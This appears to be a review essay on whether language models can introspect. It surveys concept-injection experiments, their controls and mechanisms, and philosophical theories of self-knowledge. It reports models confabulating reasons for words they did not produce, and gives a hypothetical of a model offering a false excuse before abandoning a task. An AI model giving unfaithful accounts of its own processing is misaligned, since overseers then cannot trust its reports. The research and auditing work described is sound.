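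Lindsey tested for this tendency by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed detection in the few dozen control trials. Among coherent replies to injections, Qwen claimed detection between 4% and 54% of the time depending on the layer, and Llama between 4% and 32%. On unrelated questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, the injections again caused few extra "yes" answers. (One exception was whether Qwen had a special interest in fruit, to which it said "yes" 23% of the time.)

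Questions closer to the original gave a less reassuring result. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then injected an ordinary concept vector. At one strong setting, it claimed to feel its hands 29% of the time. Asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said "yes" in 16% of coherent replies at that setting, and never without an injection. So some of the "yes" answers to the original question probably come from a tendency to agree with strange claims. At the layers tested, though, Qwen agreed most often with the claim about an injected thought.

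In the most demanding version of the test, Qwen read a transcript in which a researcher questioned another model about injected thoughts, and had to judge whether that model had received one. Qwen had no evidence either way. When the researchers injected a vector into Qwen while it read, it often said that the other model had received an injection. At many layers, it did so as often as it claimed to detect an injection in itself.

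At some early layers, Qwen answered "yes" much more often about itself than about the other model. An earlier version of the paper took this gap as evidence of direct access. Lederman and Mahowald then noticed that the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen into an equally long prompt, its detection rate at these layers also fell. A short prompt about another model produced many more "yes" answers than the long one, though often still fewer than the short prompt about Qwen. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in the earlier conclusion. The remaining gap is some evidence that the model distinguishes its own case, but it depends on the wording and on an unusual setup in which two AI models take part in one conversation.

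Another way to avoid the tendency to say "yes" is to ask a question with more than two answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, presented ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its reply, so it could not draw on anything it had already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

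| Model | Names the right position after an injection | Answers "none" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and some of the individual results were poor. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so the accuracy would be lower for concepts chosen at random. Even so, a general push towards "yes" cannot explain how a model identifies the sixth token, rather than the seventh, as the one that changed.

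### Noticing and naming

Opus 4.1's success rate counts only replies that both detected the injection and named the concept. Naming has a simple explanation that detection lacks. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", so once the model has claimed to detect a thought, the vector can supply the word that finishes the sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald found that models often noticed an injected concept but misidentified it, and that their wrong answers had little to do with the concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both Qwen (75% of 4,733) and Llama (21%). Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". But the grader was told to be very lenient and counted related words as correct,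 so some near misses may have been scored as successes.

Their other experiments separated detection from naming more directly:

- They stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They put the concept word into the conversation by replacing the model's earlier "Ok." with, for instance, "Bread." This improved naming more than detection at every layer, in both models.
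- They counted the words before the model named a concept. Wrong names appeared after about 12 words. With injections at layer 35, correct names took about 43.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then find a word for it by other means. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice the result of a mental process and make up a cause for it. If the model produces a name because the vector made it more likely, a reader can still learn something about the activations from that name, but the same is true of any other word the vector made more likely.

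Detection is harder to explain this way. A vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so it is unclear why injecting that vector would make a model claim to have received an injection unless something in the model registers the change.

### An injection or anything unusual?

The model might be responding to odd situations in general. In Lindsey's design, a trial is unusual exactly when it contains an injection, so a model that detects only oddness would give the same answers as one that detects changes to its activations. Singh and colleagues accept that the design ensures privileged access but dispute that the reports are about injections in particular.

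They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it, but they don't alter the activations directly. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injection and nothing, it reported an injection in 11% of the trials that had one, 49% of the gaslight trials, and none of the ordinary control trials. Without the gaslight trials, these results would look much like a weaker version of Lindsey's.

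They then gave the models the option of reporting a manipulated prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Prompt pushes a concept | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After an injection, Llama identified the prompt as the cause almost as often as it reported an injection. The other models also failed to distinguish the two reliably. But Llama answered "nothing" in only 22% of injection trials, compared with 66% of control trials, so its answers carried information about the injection that the text did not, even though they didn't reliably identify what kind of event had occurred.

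There are reasons not to read too much into that failure. Recognising the gaslight text takes only careful reading, yet Llama said that nothing had happened in more than half of those trials, so it may have been struggling with the task as a whole. The injections were also very early in the model. Singh and colleagues chose the layer that gave the most accurate detection, which for their main results was always one of the first eight, while Lindsey's best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. A change so close to the input may resemble a change in the words the model has read. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations.

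Other experiments suggest that odd text doesn't always produce a false report. When Lederman and Mahowald made it look as if the model had said "Bread." for no reason, Qwen and Llama claimed an injection only when there was one. Zou and colleagues replaced one of their ten tokens with the concept word, without an injection, and the models rarely pointed to it. Both changes are milder than a page of instructions about an obsession, so a general detector of oddness might have missed them. A better test would match text changes and injections by how much they change the model's activations.

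### How the models do it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026; Lindsey is a co-author) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. It identifies a group of features, called gates, that push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Earlier layers contain a very large number of other features, each sensitive to a different kind of change. An injection activates some of these, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

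The researchers tested this account by intervening on the gates. Returning the gates to their normal level during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed levels into a run without an injection made the model claim to detect one up to 25% of the time. Restoring the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept, which the researchers tested by beginning its reply with "Yes". This fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing and naming.

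The circuit also gives a reason to doubt that detection is just a push towards "yes". If it were, a vector from one concept to another that pushed towards "yes" should push towards "no" when reversed. Macar and colleagues tried both directions for 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected easily. In 23% of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection.

Zou and colleagues also found that separate parts of the model control whether it reports a change and where it locates the change, but the parts they identified are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different token, the models most often reported that token, although the effect was weaker in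 Gemma. Macar and colleagues had found that attention mattered little, but they tested single heads and whole layers, not selected groups. Their model also only had to detect a change, which may not require attention heads in the way that locating one does.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. Before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested another model, OLMo, at its published training stages. OLMo began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

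Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single fixed vector to improve the reports, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without any false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it carries no information about which trials contain an injection, so the model must already have had that information. Lederman and Mahowald also found signs of it in trials where their models denied an injection. In those trials, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as in control trials, but the last layers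 reversed this.

### Models that noticed nothing

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such ability in eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, he zeroed, scaled, replaced or added noise to some of its activations, then asked it whether its computation had changed. He compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he changed nothing.

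Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUC was 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5. There were enough trials to rule out an advantage over guessing of 0.15 percentage points of AUC or more.

Ferrara planned two further controls. The first used random disturbances that did as much damage as the real intervention, to test whether a model had noticed the particular change or only the damage, but he matched the damage for just one model. The second was an outside observer who saw only the visible text, which matters when a model has already written an answer and could notice that it looks wrong. Ferrara defined the observer's score as the best of three increasingly capable readers but ran only the weakest, an unaltered copy of the same model. This did not affect his conclusion, because the reports did not beat the sham runs and so showed no advantage that the visible text might explain. A positive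 result would have required testing the stronger readers too.

Despite the negative result, the interventions did leave something to report. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned for the task correctly classified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham runs in a test with new directions. The ordinary version gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after an intervention and separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.647. This is what one might expect from a model with a strong default answer like the one Macar and colleagues describe.

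The kind of change probably does more than model size to explain why Ferrara's models failed where others succeeded. Size alone can't explain it, since Zou and colleagues' models were no larger. A concept vector for bread resembles a pattern that the model produces when it processes that concept, while zeros and noise don't represent anything. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the usual strength, and Zou and colleagues' models located random vectors less often than chance. The successful studies had also searched for the layers and strengths that worked best, so their rates describe what a model can report under favourable conditions. Ferrara's rates are closer to what an auditor would get by altering a model and asking it about the change.

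### Which findings survive which controls

| Control | Explanation it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the labels from embeddings | The text gives the answer away | Ji-An and colleagues' and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' results no longer need privileged access |
| Keep the visible sentence fixed | The model controls its activations by choosing its words | Small, inconsistent effects remain |
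| Use the same text with and without an injection | The text gives the answer away | Detection of concepts survives; detection of zeros and noise does not appear |
| Ask unrelated questions | Injections cause "yes" answers in general | Detection survives |
| Ask about hands, a cow or another model | Injections cause "yes" answers to strange claims | Detection survives at some layers, with a smaller margin |
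| Ask for one of ten positions | Any push towards "yes" | Detection survives for selected concepts |
| Stop the injection before the reply | The vector supplies the words | Detection survives; naming weakens at later layers |
| Push the concept through the prompt | The model detects anything unusual | The open models tested fail |

The detection of injected concepts is therefore the best-supported case in this group of a model having privileged access, in the sense of access that an observer with only the text lacks. Models' reports are much less reliable about what the change was or how it came about.

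One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary use. He made it appear that Opus 4.1 had answered "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, which it could tell from the text alone because the word was out of place. But when he injected the vector for bread into the activations from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and sometimes gave a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have relied partly on its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own. A model that can do this could sometimes tell when another person or program had written part of its reply.

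## Does privileged access make an explanation faithful or introspective?

Privileged access, faithfulness and introspection are different properties, and a report can have one without the others. A report depends on privileged access if it draws on internal states that a specified observer cannot access. It is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the behaviour. Introspection, in the strongest sense, also requires the model to represent that it is in a particular state. For example, a baby cries because it is hungry, but an adult can also think "I am hungry".

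### Real states and real causes

The table gives a case for each combination of privilege and faithfulness.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | GPT-4o reports how much ceiling height matters when it chooses a condo for Macbeth, and its choices fit the report | Claude Opus 4.1 says it meant to answer "bread", because of an injected state that did not produce the word |
| Not privileged | A model says it chose C because the prompt gave a professor's opinion in favour of C, and without that opinion it chooses A | Gemini says it revised a poem by reading it aloud |

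The Macbeth case comes from Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, in which models learned random preferences from examples. As Singh and colleagues point out, these preferences are privileged only relative to an observer who sees a single conversation, since anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate them. More evidence can therefore move a report from the top row of the table to the bottom row, but it can't make the report more or less faithful. (GPT-4o's reports were only roughly faithful, even after practice.)

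Anyone who read the prompt could have guessed that the professor's opinion mattered. The explanation is still correct, and a user who had missed that line would learn something from it. Gemini's correct reports of its sampling temperature belong in the same cell of the table.

In the bread case, Lindsey had written the word into the conversation himself. The model accepted it as intentional more often after he injected a vector for bread into its earlier activations. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting the bread vector after the answer did not have a similar effect. The model's claim therefore depended on a specific earlier state, but that state had not caused the word. Similarly, a man who is angry with his brother might say he sold their car out of anger, when he sold it because it had failed its inspection.

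The model also made up reasons for having thought of the word. For "bread", it began to justify its answer, then called the justification strange and backed away from it. For another word, it confidently gave a more plausible explanation.

Gemini's account of its poem listed six steps, including jotting down phrases and picturing elephants on the savanna. Comșa and Shanahan considered whether a generous reader could find some truth in it. Gemini also said it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhyme in its first two lines probably did influence later lines. That claim may be faithful, although anyone could have made it after reading the poem. One explanation can therefore contain claims from different parts of the table.

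### Representing one's own states

Even a report that is both privileged and faithful might not involve any representation of the model's own states. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense needs second-order computation, in which a model represents its own representations. First-order representations are about the task, such as whether a film review is positive, while second-order ones are about the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess".

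This is why their sentiment analysis example doesn't count as introspection. A model that labels a review "positive" gets the label from its activations, but the label describes the review, not the activations.

Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. If tampering tends to make them larger, the rule could detect it reliably, and its message would depend on the internal state, not on any text. But the rule doesn't monitor the activations as activations. Singh and colleagues compare it to a bimetallic strip, two metals bonded together that bend as the temperature changes. Saying that the strip represents temperature explains no more than saying that it bends, unless a larger system uses the strip as a stand-in for temperature.

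Some programming languages offer a clearer example of the missing ability, called reflection. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, such as when it adds tax to a price. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, such as the fact that it is storing a number under the name "price", and act on that description. Language models always use their activations, but it is unclear whether they ever form and use descriptions of them.

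Lindsey's criteria for introspection include a similar requirement. In his example, researchers stimulate the neurons that drive a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. To avoid this problem, he asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, and inferred that a model answering "yes" must have registered something about its own state. He called this evidence indirect and acknowledged that he had not shown the representation itself. The rule about large activations also turns an internal change into a positive answer, so his inference is uncertain.

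Zou and colleagues defend a less demanding standard. They argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

The researchers tested whether reports are direct translations by combining activations from two runs with injections at different positions. One run supplied activations for the attention heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and the other supplied activations for the heads that help select the position. The models named the position from the second run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the first in 3% to 5%. When the researchers returned the first group of heads to normal, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the second group still carried information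 about the position.

These results show that a report takes more than one step, but those steps don't have to represent the model's own processing. A burglar alarm can also have separate parts, such as a main switch and a panel showing which window has opened, without representing its own processing. Zou and colleagues' evidence does rule out the simplest version of the rule about size, because random vectors as large as the concept vectors did not lead to correct answers.

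Singh and colleagues offer no decisive test of their own, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They do describe evidence that would strengthen the case:

- A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to express less confidence in an answer.
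- It should track the abnormality itself, not a cue that usually accompanies it. An experimenter could check this with activations that are large but unaltered, and others that are altered but not large.

Their experiment asked models to distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt, but they accept that success would not have been conclusive. A model might tell the two apart by their different traces without monitoring itself. It might also monitor what its states contain without knowing where those states came from.

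Training a model to report its states correctly doesn't solve the problem either. As Geiping notes in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes, if a parallel process gives the same answer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such reports. The paper acknowledges that its own trained reports are direct translations of internal states, and that a critic could call the trained model a probe. It suggests harder tasks for later work, such as comparing the importance of two internal features, which would require a model to read each state and then do something further with the results.

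### Self-knowledge without an inner monitor

The second-order condition suits theories that compare introspection to a sense directed inwards. The philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as the brain scanning itself and distinguished the scan from the states it detects. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism for this, which copies the content of a desire, adds "I desire that", and stores the result as a belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who wants his father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday forms the belief that he desires this. Higher-order theories replace the inner scan with a thought about the state.

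Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich did not explain how their mechanism could distinguish a desire from a belief. Anyone who claimed to have found a monitor inside a language model would face a similar question about how it identifies the kind of state it is monitoring.

Other philosophers think self-knowledge needs no monitor. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about world events, not by examining your mind. Alex Byrne turned this observation, which philosophers call transparency, into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. To follow the rule, you must first conclude that P is true, which means you already believe it. The rule therefore gives you a true belief about your own mind, even though it looks like a bad inference because many things are true that you don't believe.

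Similarly, a language model asked whether it believes that Stanford is south of Berkeley could work out the geography and put "I believe that" in front of the answer. This method can even give privileged access, because it often fails when applied to other people, who don't share all your beliefs. Self-simulation works much like this, since the model processes the prompt about mountains and then extracts a letter from the result. An account like Byrne's could therefore count self-simulation as self-knowledge, even though Singh and colleagues' condition excludes it.

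*Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes a common objection to transparency, that facts about political turmoil in Eastern Europe don't seem to show anything about a person's beliefs. Evans did little to explain why the method gives knowledge, and it is unclear whether he thought it worked for states other than belief, although Byrne has extended it to intention, desire and perception. According to *Premium economy*, supporters and opponents of transparency often see its not needing a special faculty for detecting mental states as a major advantage. If people can know their minds without such a faculty, a language model's correct reports are weaker evidence that it has one.

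Transparency can't explain how a model detects an injected vector, however, because nothing the prompt describes shows whether a researcher has altered the activations. People can also use transparency to learn what they believe, but not why they believe it. By thinking about two washing machines, you may learn which one you prefer, but not whether your preference is based on price or noise.

Peter Carruthers argues instead that people learn about their own beliefs and desires by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret other people. He thinks they can introspect only inner speech and visual imagery. A person may therefore have more evidence about herself than anyone else has, but she uses the same method to interpret it. The closest parallel is a language model that explains an answer by reading its own hidden reasoning, which a developer may also be able to read.

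Under Comșa and Shanahan's similar functional definition, a system could learn about itself by explaining its recent conduct, simulating what it would do, or talking to itself. They suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by privately writing several answers to a question and checking how much they agree. Song and colleagues would not count this as introspection, because an outsider could collect several answers from the model and make the same comparison.

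Singh and colleagues do not direct their criticism at the inferential or transparency accounts. They think the inferential account sets an easier standard for introspection and isn't what makes claims about models' "introspective awareness" striking. A philosopher could therefore accept all their experimental results and still say that language models introspect in Carruthers's or Byrne's sense.

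Introspection may also involve more than one process. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people form judgements about their minds by using whatever resources suit the occasion. Lindsey's results suggest that language models may be similar. Injections had the strongest effect on whether Opus 4.1 accepted a word as its own at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. The model was best at detecting injected thoughts at a later layer, where injections did not affect which words it accepted.

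### The philosophical case against introspection in language models

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that current language models do not introspect, for three reasons that are each meant to be sufficient alone. One is that introspection needs a lasting subject whose mental states it reveals. A fictional character's diary can be full of self-examination even though the character does not exist, and Zakharova thinks the same may be true of the characters that language models play. Each turn of a conversation is a separate calculation, connected to the last only by the written record. She doubts that this record gives a model the psychological continuity that a self requires.

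The argument is weaker if introspection concerns only current or very recent states, because a subject that lasts for only one reply might still be able to introspect. Zakharova anticipates this response and offers her other arguments partly for readers who accept it.

The bread experiment also shows that text isn't always the only link between turns, since the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations. Zakharova could reply that this link is much too slight to create a lasting self, and that in ordinary use a computer could recalculate those activations from the text. The dispute would then be about how much continuity a self needs, which is also controversial in the case of human selves.

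Zakharova next argues that when people introspect, they seem unable to mistake whose state they are noticing. I might be wrong about whether I am hungry, but I can't sensibly think, in Sydney Shoemaker's words, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" A model that infers its sampling temperature from a sentence can make this mistake, because a different model could have written the sentence. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own outputs better than those of other models. Song and colleagues' comparison found no such advantage, although none of the models did better than guessing.

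This argument fits temperature reports well, but it doesn't apply in the same way to injected concepts, which the model can't detect from the text. Lederman and Mahowald's experiments still produced something close to the mistake Zakharova describes. After an injection into its own activations, Qwen often reported that another model had received one. It seemed to detect the injection without identifying which model had received it. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, so this evidence is only suggestive.

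Philosophers also disagree about whether introspection must rule out mistaking someone else's state for one's own. If people know their own beliefs by interpreting themselves, as Carruthers argues, it's hard to see what would guarantee that they never make this mistake. The argument is therefore most convincing to those who already reject inferential accounts of self-knowledge.

Zakharova's last argument is that functional definitions of introspection are too broad. A smart heating system can track the temperature in each room, adjust the heating and send updates to its owner's phone. It monitors its own states and uses the information to control its behaviour, but nobody thinks it introspects. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose definition she criticises, could reply that introspection concerns mental states and the system has none. But they don't require a system to represent its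 states as mental. If the thermostat readings happened to track a person's moods, their definition would apparently count that person's looking at the display as introspection.

This is a good objection to a broad definition, but it doesn't show that language models fail a stricter one. Singh and colleagues' condition excludes an ordinary heating system, but a language model might meet it. Kammerer and Frankish chose a broad definition because they wanted to study forms of introspection unlike the human one.

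Geiping argues for studying a language model's ability to report internal states that researchers can check, and compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. The argument uses some of the older objections to introspection, which are that people have no organ for it and that nobody can check a report of a mental state against evidence from outside the person's head. Proprioception has receptors in the muscles, and other people can see whether your arm is where you say it is.

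In one test question, a model must name the "expert" that its seventeenth layer ranked highest for the word "cat". Experts are small sub-networks, and the model sends each token to only some of them. One version of Qwen has 256 experts in each layer, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess. Geiping trained open models to answer questions like this and reports that they learned to without losing other abilities.

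The approach avoids the second-order problem because Geiping's definition does not specify how the information must reach the report. It requires the report to change when the internal state changes naturally, even if the visible input stays the same. A model that meets this definition has privileged access relative to someone who sees only the text. But knowing which expert processed "cat" would rarely explain why a model made a decision.

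### What each use requires

Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour needs reports that contain information she doesn't already have, but the reports needn't be faithful. If a model gives the same false excuse every time it is about to abandon a task, the excuse is a useful warning. Nor does the model need to represent its own states as such. An outsider's prediction is just as useful if it is equally accurate.

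Similarly, a security team could use the rule about unusually large activations to detect tampering without deciding whether the rule counts as introspection, as long as it gave few false alarms and an attacker couldn't easily avoid triggering it.

Finding the cause of a decision requires faithfulness. Suppose a bank wants to know why its model refused a loan, and someone suggests the applicant's postcode was responsible. The bank can change the postcode and run the model again, whether the suggestion came from the model or an outsider. Privileged access is most valuable when it leads to a cause that no outsider would have thought to test. If the model's explanation cites an internal state, confirming that the state exists is not enough, since the state that Opus 4.1 relied on in the bread case also existed. The bank would need to remove or change the state and see whether the decision changed.

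Learning about a model's mental states, if it has any, is harder because there may be no independent way to check the answer. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the models would then accurately answer other questions about themselves, such as whether they are conscious. In Geiping's terms, the training would mostly develop proprioception, while the other questions would require introspection, so the proposal depends on training in proprioception also improving introspection. Comșa and Shanahan worry that such training could produce evidence of a "mysterious" introspective faculty without showing how the model's states cause its reports.

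The choice between theories matters most for this use. A model without an inner monitor could know its own beliefs under a transparency account but not under an inner-sense theory. If researchers found a monitor that met Singh and colleagues' condition, they would know only that the model represents something about its own processing. They would still need a theory of what makes a state a belief or a feeling to tell whether the model was reporting one.
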